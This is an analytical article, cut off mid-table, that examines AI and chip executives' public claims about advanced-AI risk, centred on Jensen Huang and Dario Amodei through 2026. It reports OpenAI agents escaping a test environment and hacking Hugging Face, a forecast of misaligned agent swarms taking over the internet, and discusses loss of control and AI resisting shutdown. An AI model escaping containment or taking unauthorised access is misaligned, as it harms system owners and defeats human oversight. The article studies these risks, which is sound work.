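# What AI and chip companies say about the safety of advanced AI, and how critics judge it

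## Who speaks for the AI industry and what kinds of claims they make

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and companies that sell the chips it runs on make conflicting public claims about how dangerous the technology is, whether engineers can make it safe, and who should write the rules for it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A week later Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said on American television that there was zero risk of AI ending the world by 2030, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

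Most people who follow this dispute cannot inspect the models, so they rely on the companies' statements, which usually reach them second-hand. The companies make several kinds of claims, and evidence that would settle one kind is often irrelevant to another. It therefore helps to know who is speaking and what kind of claim they are making before asking whether it is true.

### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a model developer is a company that trains such models. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

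Loss of control and catastrophe can each happen without the other, though speakers often treat them as the same risk. People could lose control of a system that then does expensive but repairable damage. They could also cause a catastrophe with a system that obeys them perfectly, for instance by having it design a biological weapon. A reassurance about one risk therefore doesn't cover the other.

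Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. The phrase is imprecise because this is a matter of degree. Amodei wrote that it was already starting across the industry in the summer of 2026, and by November he was asking for legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. For now, he proposes pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

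The remaining terms are political. Self-regulation means rules that an industry writes and enforces for itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted the accord that AI firms signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 as an instruction to police themselves. Regulatory capture, which critics accuse Anthropic of seeking, is regulation shaped to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Safetywashing is presenting ordinary products, research or publicity as progress on safety. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, reported that Nvidia was stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). Only a count of breaches before and after Nvidia stepped in could show whether this was safetywashing.

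### Who is speaking

Nvidia is the largest seller of processors for training and running AI models. AMD sells competing processors, Broadcom designs custom chips with large customers, and Google designs its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is by far the most vocal chip executive on safety. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia is nonetheless a major partner and supplier to both Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies most closely associated with the warnings he rejects.

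| Company | Main public voice | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | AI processors, networking equipment and the software that runs on them |
| AMD | Lisa Su, chief executive | Competing AI processors |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | The Claude models, mainly to businesses |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders | ChatGPT, and access to its models for developers |
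| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair | The Gemini models, through Google's products and cloud service |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman, head of its AI business | Office software and cloud computing with AI built in |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Advertising on its social networks |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Elon Musk | The Grok models |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | Mostly company releases and technical papers | Models, many of them free to download; Alibaba also sells cloud computing |

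Chinese developers say the least in this debate. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a comparable change of heart in September 2026. Chinese academics have signed international warnings, but their signatures don't indicate what Chinese companies intend.

Investors also speak for the AI industry. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a "techno-optimist manifesto" in 2023 and is a prominent member of the camp that wants AI to develop faster, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). David Sacks, a venture capitalist, co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, so he speaks both as an investor and as a government adviser. Google both invests in Anthropic and competes directly with it through its own AI laboratory. By July 2025 Google had invested $3 billion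 in Anthropic and Amazon had invested $8 billion, according to figures the journalist Alex Kantrowitz gave when he interviewed Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

Employees at AI companies do not always share their chief executive's views. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

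### Where they say it, and what happens if it is false

Amodei prefers to publish long essays on his own website. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, ran to 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). Huang mostly makes his claims in interviews and at press briefings. Other claims appear in testimony to legislatures, in pledges, at product launches, in the documents companies file when they sell shares, and in system cards, the reports developers publish alongside new models to describe how they tested them.

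Legal liability for a false statement depends on where it is made. In the United States, a witness who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to Congress can be guilty of a crime, even if not under oath. Share-sale documents carry the strictest rule. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that registers shares for public sale is liable to buyers for a material misstatement in the registration document, even if nobody meant to deceive. A public share sale by OpenAI would have required such a document, but Altman said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year, and gave unfinished safety work as a reason.

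Speakers face less legal risk in interviews than in filings. Securities law forbids executives of a listed company such as Nvidia from misleading investors about material facts in either setting. But an investor who sues must show intent or recklessness, and courts seldom treat a broad opinion about the future as a statement of fact. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deception of consumers, can also investigate product claims.

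California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law does not cover a chip maker's opinion of another company's models.

Company pledges are generally voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires and no regulator enforces. The White House accord, for example, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

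System cards are the most detailed of these sources, and Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A false statement in a system card might break California law, but it is much harder for outsiders to notice when a company leaves out an unflattering test.

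### Five kinds of claim

Some claims are about systems that exist now. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The test for such claims is whether people outside the company can check them, and outsiders could examine the substance of this one. VandeHei and Allen reported that experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were still alarmed enough that an emergency review group formed. Amodei's claim in July 2025 that Anthropic had got better at controlling its models with every release is harder to check. Doing so would require a definition of control, the same tests on each successive model, and someone other than Anthropic to run them.

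A forecast needs an outcome, a date and preferably a probability. In September 2026 Amodei worried that in 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That gives a window from March to September 2027. But he was forecasting what such a swarm *could* do, so the absence of an attack in that window would not refute him. Huang's estimate of zero risk is hard to confirm. We would expect the world to still be here in 2030 whether the risk was zero or five percent, so survival would barely help distinguish between the two. Readers have to judge both claims by the reasons given for them, since the outcome will provide little evidence or come too late.

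Promises are easier to check when they name an act that outsiders can observe. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Outsiders can ask who the evaluators are, when they started, what they may see and whether they can publish. Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the work had begun. The same essay contains a much weaker promise. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends on a belief inside the company, and outsiders cannot tell whether the belief has changed.

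Industry figures also recommend policies. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that governments regulate frontier models as they regulate aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. Judging such a proposal means asking whether the rule would reduce the danger, what it would cost and who would pay. Sacks objected to Anthropic's later proposals because firms that make many small custom models can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance as large laboratories can. This serious objection can be investigated, for example by estimating what the rules would cost a small firm or by exempting models below a certain size. But evidence can't fully settle any recommendation, because how much delay is worth how much safety is a question of values.

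The last kind of claim is about a rival's motives. One example is Huang's remark about executives who warn of catastrophe, which gave Hong's *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (2026) its title. Another is Amodei's comment in 2025 that the people with trillions at stake who oppose regulation have "dollar signs in all of their eyes". Nobody can observe a motive directly, but one can ask what conduct it predicts that a sincere belief would not. Sacks tried this on the night of 12 September, when he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the public would know it was a bid for regulatory capture. The test is useful but flawed, since a company that sincerely feared the technology would also keep going if it expected rivals to overtake it. Even proof of a motive would not settle whether the warning was true.

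A single statement can make more than one kind of claim. In August 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson told Fortune that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation". This was both a claim about Anthropic's motives and a forecast about the effect of its lobbying.

The best-known statement is also a mixture. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which lists nobody from Nvidia among the notable signatories.

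The *Statement on AI Risk* is worded as a recommendation, but it rests on a forecast that the risk is large enough to deserve priority. The signatories gave no probability, date or mechanism for that forecast. They also did not clarify what they thought might become extinct, as The Irish Times observed in *Mitigating risk of 'extinction' from AI technology should be 'global priority'* (2023). The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. On the page that hosts it, they explained that they wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took severe risks seriously. Because the statement was so short, people who agreed on little else could sign it. A signature is therefore poor evidence of what any one signatory expects to happen, and no evidence that they promised to do anything.

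### How a statement changes in the retelling

On 11 June 2025, at the VivaTech trade show in Paris, a questioner asked Huang about Amodei's forecast that AI could take over as many as half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang replied that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*. Huang's first complaint about Amodei was that "he believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". He said Amodei also believes that AI is so expensive that nobody else should do it, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang said this last belief explained why "they should be the only company building it".

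An Anthropic spokesperson denied this, saying that Amodei had never claimed that "only Anthropic" can build safe and powerful AI and had called for a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic. The denial does not quite match Huang's claim, because Huang had said "should" where the spokesperson said "can". The denial also puts "only Anthropic" in quotation marks, though Huang, as Nolan quoted him, said "only they". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO slams Anthropic's chief over his claims* added the company's name in square brackets. This editorial addition is a fair reading, given Huang's third point.

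Seven weeks later, Kantrowitz interviewed Amodei for the Big Technology podcast and raised a criticism "from people like Jensen" that Amodei thinks nobody else can build AI safely and so wants to control the whole industry. Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", according to the transcript published by Singju Post (2025). Kantrowitz apologised in case he had got Huang's words wrong, and Amodei answered that the words were correct. But Kantrowitz had paraphrased Huang's June claim, replacing *should* with *can* and making explicit a wish to control the industry that Huang had at most implied. Within two days, Lichtenberg had printed the paraphrase in quotation marks as a notion attributed to figures like Huang.

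Neither Huang, in the remarks Nolan reported, nor Kantrowitz, in his question, cited an occasion when Amodei said what Huang attributed to him, and Anthropic has consistently denied that he said it. Huang most likely drew a conclusion about motives from Anthropic's support for regulation and chip export controls, and reported it as Amodei's belief.

Huang and Lichtenberg also overstated the jobs forecast that started the quarrel. Amodei had said that AI *could* eliminate up to half of *entry-level* office jobs. Huang's version was that everyone will lose their jobs. Lichtenberg's was that AI *would* wipe out half of all white-collar jobs. Leaving out "entry-level" made the forecast several times larger, because entry-level jobs are only a part of white-collar work.

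### Checking a statement

The first safeguard against misreporting a view is to find a recording or transcript of the person who supposedly holds it, because a rival's summary is very weak evidence.

The scope of a claim is the detail most easily lost when others repeat it. Dina reported that Huang put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. Hong summarised this as a zero percent chance of AI doomsday, with no date, which is a far stronger claim. Warnings lose detail in the same way. Berkowitz wrote that Amodei thought a takeover of the internet could come in as little as six months, but left out the upper end of Amodei's range and his assumption that a more capable swarm would be as badly misaligned as the earlier one.

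The date of a statement matters because speakers change their positions and employers. In August 2026 Huang said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and Dina compared that with the zero from a few weeks later. Suleyman signed the 2023 statement as chief executive of a start-up, Inflection AI, and now speaks for Microsoft.

People who want to show a contradiction leave out conditions. In the July 2025 interview, Amodei said he got angry when people called him a doomer who wants to slow things down. In September 2026 he published an essay asking the industry to slow down, which Ball called a real reversal. But Amodei had also said in the interview that he would advocate slowing down a lot if models got a few years ahead while alignment techniques stayed where they were. The essay looks less like a reversal given that condition, although he worded the condition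 so loosely that a reader can't tell whether it had been met.

Writers can still infer what someone believes. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei expects to make the risks very small without much international cooperation. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he acknowledged that Amodei "doesn't explicitly say this" and explained why he read him that way. Readers can then disagree with the inference, an opening Huang didn't give them when he said "he believes" in Paris.

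### Chronology, May 2023 to November 2026

- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- **11 June 2025:** Huang characterises Amodei's views in Paris, and Anthropic denies the characterisation.
- **30 July 2025:** Amodei calls the charge that he wants to control the industry an outrageous lie.
- **26 January 2026:** Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology*.
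- **June 2026:** Amodei calls for binding, aviation-style regulation of frontier models.
- **August 2026:** Huang says laboratories should pace themselves if they feel out of control.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Musk, Altman and Hassabis back it the same day.
- **By 19 September 2026:** Huang tells CBS News that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero.
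- **29 September 2026:** AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei proposes legislation, Altman and Brockman argue for shared limits on superintelligence, and Hassabis endorses a British call for a global pact on human control of AI.

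## Testing assurances that the danger is small

Huang gave his figure of zero near the end of nine months in which, as head of Nvidia, he repeatedly told the public that fears of an AI catastrophe were overblown. He resigned on 12 November 2026, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026). His arguments still matter because other people hold them too, including some who don't sell chips.

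### Huang's case, January to September 2026

In January, on the No Priors podcast, Huang complained that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with an end-of-the-world narrative. According to the technology site TechSpot, he conceded that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists. But he thought so much pessimism was "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer".

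Huang was milder in March, when asked how Anthropic could have better handled its contract negotiations with the Pentagon. He praised the wish to warn people about what the technology can do and added, "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). By May he was arguing that apocalyptic warnings can create shortages of critical workers (Ma, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, 2026).

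In July he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He also urged policymakers not to restrict the technology because of scenarios that had not materialised.

Huang took this argument to a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September, where he said governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and not "hypothetical, theoretical harm" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*). Later that month he told CBS News there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. On 23 September The New York Times published a long interview with him by its podcast host Ezra Klein, in which he said that laboratories unable to contain their experiments would have to close.

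Huang has called safety "paramount", and he told CBS that "we should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Taken together, his statements make roughly the following argument. AI is software that people write, test and choose to release. Companies can hold back a bad product, and courts can punish them if they don't. Forecasts of extinction rest on hunches, and rules based on hunches would slow a useful technology and distract engineers from faults they could fix now. If a laboratory can't control its work, it should close.

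Huang's view shouldn't be taken as the view of the chip industry. Nobody else in the business has argued this at comparable length. The heads of AMD, Intel and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, have said little in public about existential risk. But Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, told Bloomberg some years before this dispute that he worried about people losing control of AI and wanted a way to shut such systems down.

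### "Not grounded in science"

Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, estimates that AI has a 10% chance of destroying society. When Klein asked Huang about this estimate, Huang called it irresponsible and said it had no basis in science or research (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He added that a judgement doesn't become science just because a scientist makes it (冷眸, 2026, *黄仁勋最新访谈*).

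Huang is right about that, and one of Hinton's own predictions supports him. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within about five years, or perhaps ten, but radiologists are still in demand.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made a more careful version of Huang's argument in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They considered three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no AI extinctions or close equivalents to count. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do with asteroid strikes, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is subjective judgement, but forecasters have no track record on events of this kind to show whether their judgement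 is any good. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments shouldn't base costly policies on such numbers.

But if nobody has the data or theory to support 10%, nobody has them to support 0% either. Missing evidence justifies wide uncertainty, not a confident estimate of zero. Dina noticed that Huang had earlier made only the narrower claim that apocalyptic predictions lacked a scientific basis, "which is a claim about evidence rather than about probability". He could have defended that claim without giving a number.

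Evidence also supports parts of the argument for danger. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and that Nvidia now owns. Huang explained to Klein that an agent optimises towards its objective, and that if its developers specify the objective incompletely, it will take the most direct route. Researchers who worry about alignment describe the problem in almost the same way. Huang objects to calling agents "relentless" because software has no will. The worry doesn't depend on will, however, since a chess program has none and still captures its opponent's queen.

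The remaining steps from an escaped test agent to human extinction lack evidence. A future system would have to be far more capable, its faults would have to survive testing, and people would have to fail to stop it. A sceptic can accept every reported incident and still doubt that these steps would all happen.

### "We have lots of laws"

Huang told Klein, "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it" (TechSpot, *Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down*, 2026). He is right that existing law covers a great deal. In the United States, someone harmed by a defective product can sue its maker, someone harmed by carelessness can sue even if no product was sold, and unauthorised access to a computer is a federal crime.

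Huang's advice not to ship an unsafe product would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which, as Klein pointed out, happened during testing. The federal computer crime law may also leave a gap, because it requires intentional access and it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent picks the target itself.

A bigger gap is that liability deters a company only up to what the company can pay. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A firm worth $500 billion that risks causing $5 trillion of damage would pay at most a tenth of it, and after human extinction there could be no lawsuit at all. Liability therefore deters the moderate, repeated harms that Huang has in mind better than the extreme ones he was dismissing.

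Huang's defenders could answer that fear of bankruptcy is enough to make a company try to avoid causing a $5 trillion loss, even if it doesn't expect to pay the full amount. This is plausible when executives can see the risk coming, but less so when they underestimate it or expect a rival to take the same gamble anyway. More than 1,300 laboratory employees signed a letter arguing that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. Huang rejected that premise, saying, "These are companies with agency."

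That disagreement also explains the argument over antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors but leaves each company free to stop by itself. Nobody needs an exemption if Huang is right that each company can simply stop, but if the employees are right, the law obstructs the kind of slowdown most likely to last. TechSpot reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow AI development.

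Huang went further on CBS, saying that the AI executives are "actually not asking for more laws" and want relief from existing ones, according to Hong. The first claim is wrong at least for Amodei, who had called for compulsory technical testing of frontier models three months earlier.

Huang's position leaves room for some new oversight. He told Klein that he supports outside safety auditors for AI, and compared them with the auditors who check companies' accounts. But the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, so existing law isn't enough if Huang wants AI audits to work the same way, and the comparison is weak if he wants them to be optional.

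### Harms that have not happened

Some history supports Huang's advice to the G20. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. OpenAI released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, and a law written around it in 2019 would have regulated the wrong thing.

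In 1974 leading biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because of hazards that nobody had yet observed. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and American authorities issued guidelines in 1976. The feared accidents didn't happen, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. One can read this as proof that the fears were exaggerated, or as a precaution that imposed little burden and could be reversed. The precautions didn't stop the biotechnology industry from growing.

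The main objection to waiting for actual harm is that some harms would leave no chance to recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error can't work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Car safety could improve through decades of crashes and corrections because each crash involved only a small share of drivers.

Huang accepts this reasoning when he talks about laboratories. He told Klein that if a company said it could not contain its experiments and that they would damage the world, "we have to shut the labs down" because "the cost to humanity" would be too great. He would thus regulate a hypothetical harm, closing labs because of a prediction, which is much harsher than what most of his opponents propose. His real disagreement with them is over how much evidence should trigger action.

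Huang's trigger is so extreme that it may never occur. A laboratory is unlikely to announce that containment is impossible. It is more likely to report that containment failed once, that it has fixed the cause, and that it can't rule out another failure. Huang treats such a failure as an ordinary engineering problem, while his critics think it already justifies outside supervision.

Huang's side has a good reply. People can imagine many unprecedented disasters, and some would call for opposite policies. Slowing AI, for example, might lead to deaths if it delayed a medicine or a defence against a pandemic. So a rule needs more justification than that a disaster is possible and would be terrible. One way to narrow the list is to ask for a mechanism with early steps that people can observe. One such step is escape from a test environment, which was hypothetical until OpenAI's agents did it.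 A government can now write a containment rule without taking a view on whether AI will end the world.

### Do the warnings do damage?

Part of Huang's causal claim, that pessimism scares investors away from AI, looks weak on his own figures. If it were true, 2026 should have been a poor year for AI investment. Yet Huang told the G20 meeting that Nvidia alone would invest nearly $1 trillion in American infrastructure that year, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*. In the Klein interview, he said venture capitalists had invested $500 billion in AI businesses over the previous six months, according to 董's *黄仁勋：AI"末日论"太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*.

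He might answer that investment would have been even higher without the warnings, and nobody can rule that out. But his January claim was about investment that makes AI safer, and he told Klein that most laboratories put about 80% of their effort into capability. These companies are among the best funded in the world, so a shortage of money probably isn't keeping their safety budgets small.

The claim about workers has better support. In a survey of Canadian medical students that Bo Gong and colleagues published in 2019, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said that anxiety about AI put them off. The sample was small, and students reported their intentions rather than their later choices. Still, the survey suggests that confident predictions from famous people can push some students away from useful careers. But those predictions were about jobs, and warnings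 about extinction may not have the same effect.

Even if Huang could show that warnings do harm, the warnings could still be true. A fire alarm can cause a dangerous rush for the exits whether or not there is a fire. The harm would justify more care about how people warn, which was Huang's position in March. By that standard, a warning should name the system, the danger and what to do about it. Many statements about AI catastrophe don't meet that standard, including the one-sentence statement of 2023.

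### The sceptical case from people who sell no chips

The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, called Huang an unreliable narrator who was "doubtless talking his agenda and book". A reader who agrees can look for Huang's conclusion from people without Nvidia's interests. The obvious choice is Narayanan and Kapoor, who published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

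"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, even though both transformed society. It rejects the picture of AI as a separate species that becomes superintelligent and escapes human control. Its argument depends on separating three stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent better methods, companies build products with them, and organisations slowly learn to use the products. Methods can improve within months, but adoption can take decades, especially in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. Factories took around 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

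Slow adoption leaves time to notice faults. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. A very capable system has little power until people give it access to money, machinery or important decisions, and people will normally want to see it perform reliably on smaller tasks first. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole world to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give so much power to a system that interpreted instructions so badly, because its failures would have shown up long before.

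They want governments to build resilience through measures that limit damage from many different causes, such as better cyber defences, monitoring and reporting of incidents. They oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They share Huang's doubts about catastrophe, but they want considerably more public oversight than "apply the laws we have" would provide.

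The events of 2026 challenge one step of this argument. During a test, OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face's systems that OpenAI had not decided to give them. If capable systems can acquire power that nobody granted them, then people offer themselves less protection by waiting for a record of good behaviour before granting it. But the incident was nowhere near a catastrophe, and it gave developers and governments the kind of early sign that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

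Slow adoption also offers little protection inside AI laboratories. A hospital must satisfy regulators, insurers and patients before it changes how it works, but a laboratory needs hardly anyone's permission to use AI to build better AI. Huang told Klein that such recursive self-improvement is under way and that the cycle is getting faster, though he considers it a continuation of how computer engineers have always worked.

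Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified the limits of their view in a November 2025 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, written jointly with several of their best-known opponents, including Eli Lifland, the forecaster who analysed Amodei's November 2026 essay. The two sides agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that alignment remained unsolved, and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions. Most significantly, they agreed that if someone built and deployed AI in the near future that could do essentially everything people can, it would not be a normal technology. The best independent case for calm therefore includes a forecast that this won't happen soon, and is much less reassuring to a reader who doubts that forecast.

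### What "0%" commits a speaker to

Huang gave a date in his claim to CBS but not in his claim to Axios. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe ending civilisation were one in a thousand each year. From the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, the total risk would be 1 − 0.999^4, or about 0.4%. By the end of 2100 it would be 1 − 0.999^74, or about 7%. Someone who believed this could agree that the world will almost certainly survive 2030 and still want governments to act at once. In practice, the yearly risk would rise or fall as systems became more capable and safety methods improved.

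A probability of exactly zero has a stranger property. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, can be written like this:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis, such as "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030", and E is new evidence. P(H) is the probability of H before the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability after. If P(H) is zero, P(H | E) is also zero, whatever the evidence.

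Suppose an alarming event is 50 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Someone who initially put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would raise it to about 4.8% after seeing the event, and to about 71% after a second, independent event of the same strength. Someone who started at exactly zero would stay there no matter how many such events he saw. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid starting probabilities of zero Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

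Huang was speaking on television, and he probably meant "too small to worry about". If so, the mathematics doesn't show that he was wrong, but he should tell his listeners how small he thinks the risk is and what would make him raise his estimate. He gave part of an answer in his remarks to Klein, since he would treat a laboratory's inability to contain its experiments as decisive.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

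*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers on this subject. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked different groups differently worded questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

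The best-known source on forecasters' views is a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Ezra Karger and colleagues described it in a 2023 report. The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, and 80 experts on various risks. The organisers counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Group | Question | Median answer |
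|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome because people cannot control AI, no date | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.02% |
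| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |

The researchers' answers seem unreliable, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such numbers. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet the group asked the narrower question gave the higher median. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently changed the answers a lot. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

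Being an expert in building AI also doesn't make someone an expert in how it might go wrong. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. Most of these experts therefore hadn't taken a position on one of the central arguments for the danger.

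The superforecasters, who gave low estimates of extinction risk, also underestimated the pace of AI progress. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This error doesn't prove that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction, but they based their forecasts for 2030 on slower progress than has since occurred. All of these surveys also predate the incidents of 2026.

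Huang's claim that specifies a date is close to the forecasters' estimates. Newspapers would round 0.0001% to zero, and most would round 0.02% to zero too. Whether that rounding is harmless depends on the stakes. With a world population of eight billion, a 0.02% chance of extinction means 1.6 million expected deaths, and a 0.0001% chance means 8,000. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to use them in this calculation, and the 200-fold gap between the two groups' estimates supports their objection.

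Huang's claim that the end of humanity through AI is "complete nonsense", which sets no date, has much less support. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' extinction questions put the chance at 10% or more, at least as high as the figure from Hinton that Huang called irresponsible.

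## Testing the claim that engineering will make AI safe in time

Someone could accept the researchers' estimates of 5% or 10% and still feel calm if they expected engineers to remove the danger in time. Huang expects roughly that, and at a Salesforce conference in September 2026 he treated rogue agents and other safety issues as engineering problems that the people who write the software could solve, according to ABC News' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

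The claim that engineering will make AI safe in time comes in three versions. Huang compares AI with cars, which became much safer as the technology matured. Nvidia also offers security products that are meant to contain AI agents whatever the agents try to do. AI developers have a more ambitious version, in which AI systems do most of the alignment research.

All these versions are partly claims about speed. Nobody in this dispute denies that engineers fix faults all the time. The disagreement is about whether they will fix the important ones before AI systems can do irreversible damage.

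### Safer with age, like cars

Huang made the car comparison at the G20 meeting in September. His point, as Hong summarised it, was that the technology can become safer as it advances. American road statistics support this claim for cars.

| Year | US road deaths (rounded) | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
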